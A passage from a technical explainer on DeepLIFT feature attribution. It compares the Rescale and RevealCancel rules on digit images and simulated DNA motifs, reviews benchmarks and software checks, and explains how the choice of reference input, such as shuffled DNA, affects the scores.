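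The Python package SHAP implements DeepSHAP in DeepExplainer. Version 0.54.1, released in October 2026, still describes PyTorch support as preliminary. Contributors have been adding support for layers one at a time. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), they added Identity, which returns its input unchanged, in June 2025 and Flatten, which only rearranges its input, in October.

### Checking the sum

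Because there are so many special cases, users should compare the sum of the scores with the change in the output whenever they explain a new architecture. In the example at the start of this section, the scores sum to 8 but the output changes by 4, which reveals the missing product rule. SHAP makes this comparison by default, and its older TensorFlow code stops with an error if the discrepancy reaches 0.01. Captum calculates the discrepancy only on request.

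tangermeme demonstrates what can happen without the check. The model in its test predicts where along a stretch of DNA the protein GATA2 binds. To reduce the prediction to one number, the test multiplies each position's logit by its softmax probability and adds up the products. The software at first treated this product as linear, and the discrepancies for 20 references ranged from 0.66 to 1.40. After the user registered the operation as nonlinear, they fell below 0.000001.

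The wrong scores looked plausible. They highlighted a weakened version of GATA2's binding pattern, even though the model's prediction showed no clear binding there. The corrected scores did not highlight it. An earlier version of Captum gave the same kind of wrong scores without a warning.

Rounding can also cause small discrepancies. In tangermeme's tests, these were around 0.0000001 on a CPU and up to 0.0001 on a GPU, whereas a missing rule usually caused discrepancies above 0.01. Repeating the calculation with 64-bit numbers helps distinguish the two, because it shrinks rounding errors but doesn't correct for a missing rule.

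Different treatments of a product can all pass the check. Consider $y = (x_1 - x_2)\,x_3$ at (1, 1, 2) with a reference of zero. The first factor is 0 at both the input and the reference, so the output doesn't change. The preprint's product rule gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 1 and −1, which are their Shapley values. SHAP's older code sets the multiplier of an unchanged factor to 0, so both inputs score 0. Captum uses the ordinary derivative instead, which gives scores of 2 and −2.

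## Erasing pixels from handwritten digits: how the rules compare on trained networks

Examples on small networks show how the rules differ, but not how often those differences matter after training. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues compared the rules on a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, white on black. The network had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, followed by a fully connected layer and a softmax over the ten digits. It classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. They used an all-black image as the reference.

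### Turning an 8 into a 3 or a 6

Erasing the left side of both loops of an 8 leaves a 3, and erasing the upper right side leaves something like a 6. If a method finds the pixels that make the network prefer "8" to "3", erasing them should move the network's prediction towards "3".

For each pixel, Shrikumar and colleagues subtracted the score for the target class from the score for the original class. For the conversion from 8 to 3, this gives

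$$S_i = C(x_i, y_8) - C(x_i, y_3).$$

A pixel that contributes 0.6 to the logit for "8" and −0.4 to the logit for "3" has an $S_i$ of 1, while a pixel that contributes 0.5 to both has an $S_i$ of 0. They erased the pixels with the highest values first, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and left any pixel whose value was not positive. They then measured how far the log-odds between the two classes had moved. With a softmax, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits:

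$$\log\frac{p_8}{p_3} = y_8 - y_3.$$

They repeated this on about 1,000 test images of the original digit.

RevealCancel did better than the other backpropagation methods, and replacing it with Rescale on various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients gave similar results with 5 and 10 intervals, and both were close to gradient×input. Guided backpropagation did poorly at telling the classes apart, perhaps because it discards negative signals.

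The paper illustrates the results with an image of an 8 for which gradient×input or integrated gradients produced the largest shift towards 6. This choice favours the competing methods, so it does not explain RevealCancel's advantage.

Hidden conflicts could explain the advantage. Suppose a unit detects the right-hand strokes of a 3, and left-hand strokes suppress it:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9\,r - l), \qquad y_3 = h.$$

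An 8 has both kinds of stroke, so $r = l = 1$ and the unit is off. This is the heart-attack neuron with different labels, so Rescale, gradient×input and integrated gradients again score both inputs 0 and give no reason to erase either kind of stroke. RevealCancel gives the left-hand strokes −0.45, which raises their $S_i$ by 0.45 and favours erasing them. Doing so switches the unit on and raises the logit for "3" by 0.9. The experiment did not test whether the trained network contained many such units.

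### Were saturation and thresholds rare?

Integrated gradients and gradient×input performed similarly, so Shrikumar and colleagues inferred that saturation and threshold problems are uncommon on MNIST. Integrated gradients corrects both problems and should have done better than gradient×input if they had affected many important pixels.

The small networks support this reasoning, because the saturated network and the threshold neuron both depend on a bias. A trained network whose biases are small compared with its other terms would be close to the bias-free case, where gradient×input, integrated gradients and Rescale agree. Only RevealCancel would then give clearly different scores.

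However, the evidence is indirect. The test uses only the order of the pixels and the sign of $S_i$, so two methods can assign different scores and do equally well. The result also comes from one network and an easy dataset, so it is limited evidence of how the methods compare on networks where saturation is common.

### What erasing pixels cannot show

An erased pixel is set to 0 (black), which is also its reference value. The test and the scores therefore both compare the original pixel with a black one, so the test cannot show whether black was a good reference. A method that measured differences from grey would be at a disadvantage even if its scores were correct for that reference.

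The black reference also limits which conversions are possible. A background pixel equals its reference, so DeepLIFT gives it a score of 0, and erasing it changes nothing. Turning a 3 into an 8 would require adding strokes, so the test cannot measure whether a method can identify where they should go.

Erasing pixels may also create images unlike any in the training data, such as an 8 with scattered gaps, so a shift in the log-odds could partly reflect the network's response to damaged images. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) raises this problem for erasing tests in general. Retraining the network on the altered images is one remedy, but it takes a lot of computation and tests a different network from the one used to compute the scores.

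### Sensitivity-n: predicting the effect of removing any group

Ancona and colleagues developed a test that uses random groups of inputs instead of the inputs a method ranks highest. An attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-$n$ if, for every group of $n$ inputs, the group's scores add up to the fall in the output when all of them are set to zero. When $n$ is the total number of inputs and the reference is zero, Sensitivity-$n$ is the same as summation-to-delta.

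The saturated network at (1, 1) shows why a method may satisfy the condition for one group size but not another:

| Inputs removed | Fall in output | Sum of DeepLIFT scores (½, ½) | Sum of single-deletion scores (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i_1$ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| $i_2$ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No pair of scores can match all three rows, because the first two rows require both scores to be 0 and the third requires them to add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they tested satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly on the task.

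They therefore measured how close each method came. For each image or text, they drew 100 random groups of each size, from one input up to about 80% of all inputs. They calculated the correlation between the groups' total scores and the actual changes in the output, and averaged it over about 1,000 samples. A correlation of 1 means the scores predict the changes perfectly, up to a constant and a scale factor.

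The tests covered MNIST networks with four different activation functions, image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and two networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The tests included Rescale but not RevealCancel. Rescale and integrated gradients gave very similar results on most tasks, so Ancona and colleagues recommended Rescale as a faster approximation. The exception was an LSTM for film reviews, on which DeepLIFT failed because of the gate products discussed earlier.

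Deleting inputs one at a time best predicted the effect of small groups of inputs, but became less accurate as the groups grew. Integrated gradients and Rescale were better suited to the joint effects of larger groups. On Inception V3, a deep ImageNet classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether an input raised or lowered the output, so agreement between Rescale and integrated gradients is not evidence that either is accurate.

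The MNIST results also can't be compared directly with those of the 2017 erasing test. Ancona and colleagues scaled the pixels from −1 for the background to 1 for a stroke, so their zero reference was mid-grey. Setting a background pixel to zero made it lighter, and background pixels could receive credit. In one example, integrated gradients highlighted the empty centre of a 0, whose pixels would have scored zero with a black reference.

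### Why the scores depend on the class

Converting an 8 to a 3 by erasing pixels works only if a method gives different scores for the two classes. Sixt and colleagues found that many methods with their own backward rules give nearly the same scores for different classes. They tested the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and a smaller CIFAR-10 network, using 200 images. DeepLIFT was the only method of this kind to pass their test.

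One of their tests compared the scores for the correct class with those for a randomly chosen class. Another replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer. The scores should change in both cases, but they stayed almost the same for the failing methods, which included guided backpropagation and versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that follow only positive contributions.

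The cause, for rules that pass back only positive credit, is repeated multiplication by non-negative numbers. Suppose a network has two classes, and each layer turns the credit $(a, b)$ into $(a + b, a - b)$ on the way back. One class starts with the credit (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). Now remove the negative term, so that each layer gives $(a + b, a)$ instead:

| Layers passed | With the negative term | Without it |
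|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 2) and (2, −2) | (3, 2) and (2, 1) |
| 6 | (8, 0) and (0, 8) | (13, 8) and (8, 5) |

Without the negative term, the two classes have almost the same proportions, 1.625 to 1 and 1.6 to 1. Heatmaps usually show only relative scores, so the two explanations would look nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices converge in this way under mild conditions.

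DeepLIFT avoids this because its Linear rule lets credit from the negative side of one layer affect the positive side of the layer before it, and vice versa, when a weight is negative. With Rescale, the Linear rule amounts to multiplying by the signed weights, as an ordinary gradient does.

To test this explanation, Sixt and colleagues passed positive credit back only through positive weights and negative credit only through negative weights. This altered version of DeepLIFT converged and no longer depended on the class, as their theory predicted.

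A method must pass these tests to explain a particular class, but passing is not enough, because random numbers drawn separately for each class would also change with the class.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons use larger networks and more varied measures, but they don't settle whether DeepLIFT or integrated gradients is more accurate. *DECAF* (You, 2026) compared several methods on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, an image transformer. One test divided each ImageNet picture into 16 patches and checked whether the scores ranked the patches by the effect of deleting each one. Another used FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures with labelled parts, and replaced the parts with background texture or a plausible filling. DeepLIFT did better than integrated gradients on the first test and worse on the second.

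*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tested DeepLIFT's Rescale rule only on convolutional networks. One measure was the share of the scores that fell inside the object's outline. Another, pixel flipping, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the image's mean value and tracked the class's logit, much like the MNIST test. Rescale beat integrated gradients on both measures, but LRP rules did best on pixel flipping and also placed a larger share of their scores inside the object than Rescale did.

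*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) ranked attribution methods on ten measures of how well their scores predict a model's behaviour. DeepLIFT's average rank was close to that of integrated gradients on two of three ImageNet tasks and clearly worse on the third.

| Test | Better result | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, deleting patches | Higher | 0.341 | 0.242 |
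| FunnyBirds, replacing parts | Higher | 0.197 | 0.271 |
| Share of scores inside the object | Higher | 0.543 | 0.510 |
| Pixel flipping, first 20% | Lower | 5.29 | 5.83 |
| Average rank on three ImageNet tasks | Lower | 7.8, 6.9, 8.4 | 7.6, 7.0, 5.4 |

The first two rows use 32 steps for integrated gradients. A variant of integrated gradients scored 0.295 on patches and 0.200 on bird parts, which narrows the gap on both tests. These rows average results over three networks, including a transformer, where products of activations can make the two methods diverge, so they don't contradict the close agreement that Ancona and colleagues found on simpler networks.

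Both methods fell behind some alternatives. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from altered copies of the image, scored 0.447 on the patch test, where it had an advantage because it measures the effects of deletions directly. But it took 216 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.1 for DeepLIFT and 28.7 for integrated gradients. Speed remains DeepLIFT's clearest advantage. It was about nine times as fast as integrated gradients and used about an eighth of the memory.

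*H-Sets* (2026) included DeepLIFT in a comparison of image methods and found it occasionally competitive on sparsity, which measures how strongly the scores concentrate on a few pixels. Sparse scores are easier to read, but they can concentrate on the wrong pixels.

Sarpong and Commey report that different benchmarks give conflicting results about which method is most faithful to the model. They cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

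The recent results provide little evidence about RevealCancel. *DECAF*, *DeepFaith* and *H-Sets* list the method only as DeepLIFT, which probably means Rescale, since most current software offers only that rule. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which applies DeepLIFT to network traffic, explicitly uses Rescale. The tests on tabular data described earlier also omitted RevealCancel. Its advantage over Rescale in the 2017 digit experiment therefore still needs testing on modern image classifiers.

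## Finding two motifs in simulated DNA: when to use which rule

Shrikumar and colleagues got the best results on handwritten digits by using RevealCancel at every layer, but on DNA they did better with a mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel. They used simulated sequences for the DNA test because the true answer is usually unknown in real DNA, as *inMOTIFin* (2025) notes.

### DNA as input to a network

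DNA is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Regulatory proteins control genes by binding to short patterns in this string, called motifs. The protein GATA1, for example, binds to sequences such as GATAA and GATTA. A motif is usually represented by a table of the probability of each letter at each position, so one motif covers many similar sequences.

One-hot coding gives the network four inputs for each position in the DNA, one per letter. The input for the letter present is 1 and the other three are 0, so G becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). A sequence of 200 letters has 800 inputs. Adding the four scores at each position gives one score per letter of the sequence.

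Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters, drawing A and T with probability 0.3 each and C and G with probability 0.2 each. They then inserted motifs for GATA1 and for a second protein, TAL1, at random positions that did not overlap. The sequences formed four equal groups, and the network learned three yes-or-no tasks:

| Motifs inserted | Both present? | GATA1 present? | TAL1 present? |
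|---|---|---|---|
| GATA1 and TAL1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GATA1 only | No | Yes | No |
| TAL1 only | No | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

Each motif appeared up to three times in a sequence. The 2017 paper numbers the tasks from 1 when it describes the design and from 0 when it reports the results, so "task 1" means "both present" in the design description and "GATA1 present" in the results.

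The network had two convolutional layers, a layer that averaged the activation of each filter (one set of convolutional weights) over the whole sequence, and one fully connected layer. The reference input used the background frequency of each letter, which the next section discusses.

### Measuring the strength of a match

Random letters can resemble a motif by chance, so the test needed a measure of how well a stretch of DNA $s$ matches. Shrikumar and colleagues used the log-odds

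$$\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{motif})}{P(s \mid \text{background})}.$$

A simplified motif might give each letter of GATA a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three letters. GATA then has a probability of 0.6561 under the motif and 0.0054 under the background, so its log-odds (natural log) are about 4.8. GATC has probabilities of 0.0243 and 0.0036, so its log-odds are about 1.9.

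For each test sequence, they found the five best matches to each motif and added up the scores of the letters in each match. They wanted an attribution method to have five properties, which they listed for TAL1 and applied to GATA1 in the same way:

1. TAL1 motifs get high scores in the TAL1 task.
2. TAL1 motifs get low scores in the GATA1 task.
3. Stronger matches get higher scores.
4. Both motifs get high scores in the both-present task.
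5. In that task, scores are higher when a sequence contains both motifs than when it contains only one.

### How the methods did

The paper reports no failures on the first property. The other results were:

| Method | Problems reported |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation × input | Credited TAL1 in the GATA1 task (2), jumped at weak matches (3), did not separate sequences with both motifs from those with one (5) |
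| Gradient×input | Jumped at weak matches (3), sometimes missed TAL1 in the both-present task (4) |
| Integrated gradients | Sometimes missed TAL1 in the both-present task (4) |
| Rescale at every layer | Sometimes missed TAL1 in the both-present task (4) |
| RevealCancel at every layer | Noisy scores |
| Rescale on convolutional layers, RevealCancel on the dense layer | None of the above, and less noise than RevealCancel at every layer |

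The paper's text lists guided backpropagation's last problem under the fourth property, but by the paper's definitions that problem belongs under the fifth. Guided backpropagation never missed a strong TAL1 match in the both-present task.

Gradient×input and guided backpropagation showed the threshold problem in a trained network. Their scores rose suddenly at log-odds of about 7 and then barely distinguished good matches from excellent ones. These two methods can also score weak matches too highly, such as the CAGTTG that occurred by chance in one sequence and differs by one letter from CAGATG, the core of the TAL1 motif. Scores from integrated gradients and all versions of DeepLIFT rose more gradually.

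Shrikumar and colleagues checked for missed motifs among strong TAL1 matches (log-odds above 7) in sequences that contained both motifs. They counted a match as missed if its total score in the both-present task was zero or negative. Gradient×input, integrated gradients and Rescale all missed some matches, while RevealCancel on the dense layer missed none. The task requires both motifs, much as the output of the minimum network depends on both inputs.

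RevealCancel's scores also fell into tiers, because copies of a motif share the credit, as redundant inputs do in the saturated network. Anyone comparing scores between sequences should therefore first count the copies in each.

### Why the convolutional layers use Rescale

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the noise comes from convolutional units that act as motif detectors. If such a unit doesn't fire, its inputs may be a partial match that occurred by chance. Rescale gives these inputs no importance, but RevealCancel can give them some.

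A detector for GATA illustrates this. Each correct letter adds 1 to the pre-activation, each wrong letter subtracts 2, and the bias is −2:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{correct letters} - 2 \times \text{wrong letters} - 2).$$

The word GATA gives a pre-activation of 4 − 2 = 2, so the unit fires. GATC has three correct letters and one wrong one, which gives 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so the unit stays off. To keep the sums short, let the reference be all zeros, where the pre-activation is just the bias:

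| Letters of GATC included | Pre-activation | $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 |
| G, A and T | 1 | 1 |
| C | −4 | 0 |
| All four | −1 | 0 |

The output is 0 on both the reference and the input, so the Rescale multiplier is $0/1 = 0$ and every letter scores 0. RevealCancel gives

$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(0 - 0) = 0.5, \qquad \Delta h^- = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(0 - 1) = -0.5.$$

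The letters G, A and T share the 0.5, so each scores about 0.17, while C scores −0.5. Later layers multiply these scores by the unit's multiplier. The four scores still add up to 0, but on a plot they look like a small motif with one harmful letter.

When a detector's output is 0, RevealCancel gives its inputs nonzero scores only if the positive terms alone would have switched it on. Here that takes three correct letters, so words with two or fewer correct letters score 0 under both rules. But with the simulation's background frequencies, a random 200-letter sequence contains on average about 12 words that differ from GATA by one letter, compared with about one exact match. A sequence can therefore have many more near matches with nonzero scores than real motifs.

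The arithmetic is the same as for the heart-attack neuron, where RevealCancel usefully showed that one symptom had suppressed the effect of another, but the meaning of the suppressed inputs differs. In a convolutional layer, a suppressed input may be three letters that match by chance. It is more likely to be a real motif in the dense layer, whose inputs summarise which motifs the convolutional layers found anywhere in the sequence.

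The argument depends on the filters behaving like motif detectors. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) points out that trained networks often spread a motif over several filters and layers. A silent unit could then hold part of a real motif, and Rescale would discard that part along with the noise.

kundajelab's software offers the mixture as a setting called "GenomicsDefault".

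### The simpler 2016 simulation

The 2016 preprint included a smaller test with the patterns GATA and CAGATG. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise sequences of 200 letters that contained both patterns. The negative examples contained only one of them, once or twice, so finding a single pattern was not enough. The network had one convolutional layer with 20 filters, a max-pooling layer and two dense layers.

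It reached an auROC of 0.907, meaning it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one about 91% of the time. Most of its errors came from patterns that arose by chance in the background. This is a serious problem for short patterns. If all four letters are equally likely, about 54% of random 200-letter sequences contain the word GATA. A sequence labelled negative because only CAGATG was inserted may therefore contain both words.

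Tseng and colleagues dealt with this problem by scanning their random backgrounds and discarding any chance matches. They calculated that a six-letter GATA motif would otherwise appear in over 12% of their 500-letter backgrounds.

In the sequence shown in the preprint, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient×input missed GATA. DeepLIFT had only the Rescale rule at the time, so Rescale can highlight both motifs when a task requires two. This fits the 2017 results, in which Rescale missed TAL1 only occasionally. But the preprint compared DeepLIFT only with gradient×input and didn't count how often each method missed a pattern, so it provides little evidence of how reliable Rescale was.

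### Did the mixture hold up in later tests?

The first of the later tests reused the 2017 design. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) measured how closely several methods approximated Shapley values on 50 sequences. They estimated the Shapley values by sampling, with about 800,000 iterations per sequence.

The mixture came closer to these values than any other backpropagation method, including Rescale alone and RevealCancel alone. Only sampling methods and the paper's own method, which approximates Shapley values by passing probability distributions through the network, did better. This result supports both halves of the recipe, but only on the kind of data the recipe was designed for. The comparison also measures agreement with Shapley values rather than success at finding motifs.

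Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, tested the mixture on harder data. They started from real 400-letter DNA regions that were accessible to proteins in one of five cell types. One program located the known motifs in each region, and another shuffled the DNA and put the motifs back in their original places. The negative sequences also contained motifs, so a network had to learn which combinations and positions mattered.

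For each cell type, Prakash and colleagues fine-tuned two networks that started from the published weights of earlier DNA models, DeepSEA Beluga and Basset. They ranked the letters of each sequence by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and checked whether letters inside motifs ranked above the rest. The main results for DeepLIFT were:

- Rescale at every layer did about as well as the mixture.
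- The mixture was slightly better on the Basset networks.
- The choice of reference mattered more than the choice of rule.

The benefit of RevealCancel on the dense layer was therefore much smaller than the 2017 simulation suggested. The way success was measured may partly explain this. A motif that gets too little credit still counts as found if its letters outrank the background, and so does a motif with the wrong sign, so the test could miss some errors that RevealCancel corrects. The comparison didn't include RevealCancel at every layer, so it provides no new evidence about noise in the convolutional layers.

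DeepLIFT had the best results overall, followed by mutating one letter at a time. Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient×input. Prakash and colleagues suspect this is because the method follows a straight line from the reference to the input. Halfway between an A and a G, the input is half of each letter, and the network was never trained on such inputs. They found that the network's output could move away from its final value along this line rather than steadily approach it. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 20 made almost no difference.

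Their results also show that a simple simulation can mislead. Earlier researchers had recommended a method based on Grad-CAM after testing it on a variation of the 2017 data with only TAL1. The method gives each filter one weight for the whole sequence, which was enough in that test because the motif's position and surroundings didn't matter. The method did poorly on the more realistic data, especially on the networks with short filters.

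### Noisy scores on individual sequences

In 2024, Tseng and colleagues built another simulation with the same two proteins, but a sequence was positive if it contained a motif for TAL1, GATA1 or both. They computed scores with DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and single-letter mutations. In five example sequences, the scores were so noisy that the motifs were hard to locate, and the three methods sometimes differed even on whether a motif had raised or lowered the output.

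The network itself may have contributed to the noise. The caption to these examples describes its accuracy as near-perfect, but the paper's results table lists 83.8% for the standard network on this task. The DeepSHAP scores came from Captum, which offers only Rescale, so the study doesn't show whether combining Rescale with RevealCancel would have reduced the noise.

MoDISco, a program that groups similar high-scoring stretches across many sequences, recovered both motifs from the DeepSHAP scores. However, it found TAL1 ten times and GATA1 three times, along with seven patterns that matched neither. Noisy scores can still show which motifs a network has learned, but they are less reliable for finding the motif in a single sequence.

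Similar difficulties occur with real DNA. *Position* (2026) applied several attribution methods to the genomic model NTv3 and compared their scores with experimentally confirmed binding sites. All the methods did reasonably well on the strong motif of the protein CTCF, but for SP1 and TBP the high-scoring regions rarely overlapped the true sites. A test with two clear motifs in random DNA is closer to the easier CTCF case.

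### Choosing a rule in practice

Most genomics software now comes with the rule already chosen. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* introduces DeepLIFT using only the "rescale" correction. SHAP's *DeepExplainer Genomics Example* applies Rescale at every layer even to the network from the DeepLIFT paper's own simulation, and it turns off the check that the scores add up to the change in the output.

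The results of Prakash and colleagues suggest that Rescale alone locates motifs almost as well as the mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel. The mixture requires older software, but it is worth the trouble when a user wants to know whether a prediction depends on two motifs together, because Rescale missed TAL1 in that case. A user who can't run RevealCancel can scramble every copy of one motif and see whether the output falls. This takes one forward pass for each scrambled sequence and can reveal a motif that the network depends on but Rescale scored at zero.

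## Shuffled DNA as the reference: choosing and averaging references

When Prakash and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on realistic DNA, the choice of reference mattered more than the choice of rule. Choosing a reference for DNA is difficult because DNA has no blank input comparable to a black image. Every position in a sequence contains A, C, G or T, and none of these letters represents an empty position.

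### What each reference holds fixed

Researchers mainly use three references for DNA:

| Reference | Input at each position | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | No letter | Only the length |
| Background frequencies | A fraction of each letter, such as 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, C, G and T | The length and the typical share of each letter |
| Dinucleotide shuffle | One real letter | The sequence's own letters and neighbouring pairs |

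An all-zeros input is unlike anything in the training data. Shrikumar and colleagues used one in the 2016 preprint, but they first normalized the weights of the first convolutional layer. At each position of a filter, they subtracted the mean of the four letters' weights from all four and added it to the bias. This doesn't change the output for real sequences, because each position contains exactly one letter. On an all-zeros input, the filter's pre-activation becomes its average over the four letters, so the reference is equivalent to one with 0.25 of each letter. Without the normalization, the scores would also include the effect of having any letter at all.

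For the two-motif simulation in the 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues used the background frequencies in the table as the reference. They also got sensible results by averaging over shuffled copies of each sequence. A frequency reference is the same for every sequence, and each of its positions is a mix of the four bases, which never occurs in real DNA.

A dinucleotide shuffle rearranges the letters but keeps the number of each neighbouring pair. For example, it could turn ACAGA into AGACA, since both contain the pairs AC, CA, AG and GA. An ordinary shuffle could produce AAACG, which has the same letters but introduces the pair CG. Cells often attach methyl groups to this pair, so a network may respond to it even outside a motif. A dinucleotide shuffle usually breaks up longer patterns such as GATA.

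The choice of reference matters when a network responds to the overall mix of letters. Suppose the output is the number of Gs and Cs, and a 200-letter sequence contains 120 of them. With the background frequencies above, the reference output is 80 and the scores add up to 40. A shuffled copy still contains 120 Gs and Cs, so the scores add up to 0. Averaged over many ordinary shuffles, each G or C still gets 0.4 and each A or T gets −0.6.

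kundajelab advises users to choose a reference that keeps the properties they don't care about and scrambles the ones they do. The repository also recommends running the model on the reference to check that the output is what one would expect.

### Black, blurred and random images

The same advice helps explain why two references gave different results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The 2017 paper's supplement compared a black reference with a blurred copy of each image. According to kundajelab, the blurred reference made the outlines of objects stand out, while the black one gave more confusing results, possibly because the network was also responding to colour. A black reference removes both colour and edges, while blurring removes sharp edges but keeps most of the colour, so the scores from the blurred reference mainly explain the edges.

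In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee compare a black reference with a set of 1,000 random training images used as references, on another CIFAR-10 network. With the black reference, dark pixels got little credit even where they seemed important to the picture, much as the black background of the digit images scored 0. Averaging over the random images gave the dark pixels much more credit.

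Real examples also allow more specific comparisons. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explain a network's prediction of a 74-year-old man's 15-year mortality risk. When the references come from the general population, his age and sex get much of the credit. When they are only other older men, his sex gets no credit, his age gets less and his physical activity gets more.

### Scoring one position

Suppose the sequence has an A at some position, and the multipliers there are 0.4 for A, −0.1 for C, 0 for G and 0.1 for T. With background frequencies as the reference, all four inputs differ from their reference values:

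| Letter | Input | Reference | Difference | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.02 |
| G | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.03 |

The score for the position is 0.27, the sum of the contributions of all four letters. The absent letters count because putting an A there also removes the fractions of C, G and T in the reference. Reporting only the 0.28 from the A would break summation-to-delta. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) therefore tells users to assign all four contributions to the letter that is present.

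If $r_k$ is the reference value of letter $k$ and $m_k$ is its multiplier, the score of the observed letter is

$$m_{\text{observed}} - \sum_k r_k m_k.$$

For the background frequencies, this is 0.4 − 0.13 = 0.27. If the reference is a real sequence, the sum is the multiplier of the reference letter. With a T in the reference, the score is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and with an A it is 0. The zero means only that the A matches this reference, not that it is unimportant.

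These examples keep the multipliers constant to isolate the effect of the reference letter. In a real network, the multipliers also change with the reference.

### Averaging over several shuffles

To avoid these accidental zeros, users compute scores against several shuffled copies and average them. Suppose that ten shuffles have three As, two Cs, two Gs and three Ts at the position above. The scores against these letters are 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so the average is

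$$\frac{3 \times 0 + 2 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.4 + 3 \times 0.3}{10} = 0.27.$$

A single shuffle could give any of those four scores. If each shuffle's letter at this position is drawn independently from the background frequencies, the standard deviation of the average score is 0.19 with one shuffle, 0.06 with ten, 0.04 with twenty and 0.03 with fifty.

Tangermeme's *Tutorial A3* shows a similar pattern on a trained network. It plots the scores for a sequence containing two copies of the same motif, using 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50 shuffles. With only one shuffle, several letters in the second copy score zero by coincidence. The scores of the two copies look more alike as the number of shuffles grows, but each increase makes less difference than the last.

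The average of ten scores matches the score against background frequencies here because the multipliers are constant. In a nonlinear network, averaging the scores can give a different result from averaging the references first. Consider a unit that switches on only for the word GA:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(g + a - 1),$$

where $g$ is 1 if the first letter is G and $a$ is 1 if the second letter is A. Suppose the input is GA and there are two references, GA and CT:

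| Reference | Output on the reference | Score of G | Score of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CT | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two rows above | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One blended reference, halfway between GA and CT | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Half a G and half an A are not enough to switch the unit on, so the blended reference has an output of 0. The real references have an average output of 0.5. The blended reference therefore gives a total score of 1, twice the average rise from the real references.

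A short motif can easily appear in a shuffled copy by chance, as GA does here, so a single shuffle may be a poor example of DNA without the motif.

Each additional reference requires more computation, so DeepLIFT's speed matters more when there are many. With 20 references, DeepLIFT takes 20 backward passes per sequence, while integrated gradients with 20 steps per reference takes 400. tangermeme processes pairs of sequences and references in batches, so the references don't all have to fit in memory at once.

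tangermeme also warns users to keep the same shuffles when comparing scores for different outputs of a model. Otherwise, some of the difference may come from the references. Users can also shuffle only part of a sequence to focus on one region. Everything outside that region then scores zero, because it is identical in the input and the reference.

### Scores for letters that are not present

The multipliers at a position also indicate which other letters the network would favour there. Shrikumar and colleagues define a hypothetical score as an estimate of the score a letter would get if it replaced the observed one. The calculation keeps the current multipliers and changes only the input letter:

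$$H_\ell = m_\ell - \sum_k r_k m_k.$$

For the position above, with background frequencies as the reference, the hypothetical scores are:

| Letter | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical score | 0.27 | −0.23 | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The entry for A is the actual score because A is the observed letter. The network favours A, followed by T.

tangermeme applies this correction automatically. For each reference, it subtracts the reference letter's multiplier from those of all four letters, then averages the results. The tutorial notes that other implementations usually return the raw multipliers, which would give this A a value of 0.4 regardless of the reference letter. A user who plotted those values as scores would give credit to letters that match the reference.

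The motif-finding program TF-MoDISco, called MoDISco in the previous section, uses hypothetical scores to compare short stretches of DNA. For example, if the binding sites GATAA and GATTA had similar hypothetical scores, that would show that the network accepts either A or T in the fourth position. Shrikumar and colleagues found that using hypothetical scores improved the program's results.

However, a hypothetical score can differ from the score a letter would get if the sequence were actually mutated. Suppose the detector for GA receives the word GC and the reference is CT. The pre-activation rises from −1 to 0, but the output stays at 0, so the Rescale multiplier is 0, and so is the hypothetical score for an A in the second position. Actually changing the C to an A would raise the output to 1 and give both letters a score of 0.5.

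### What DeepSHAP estimates

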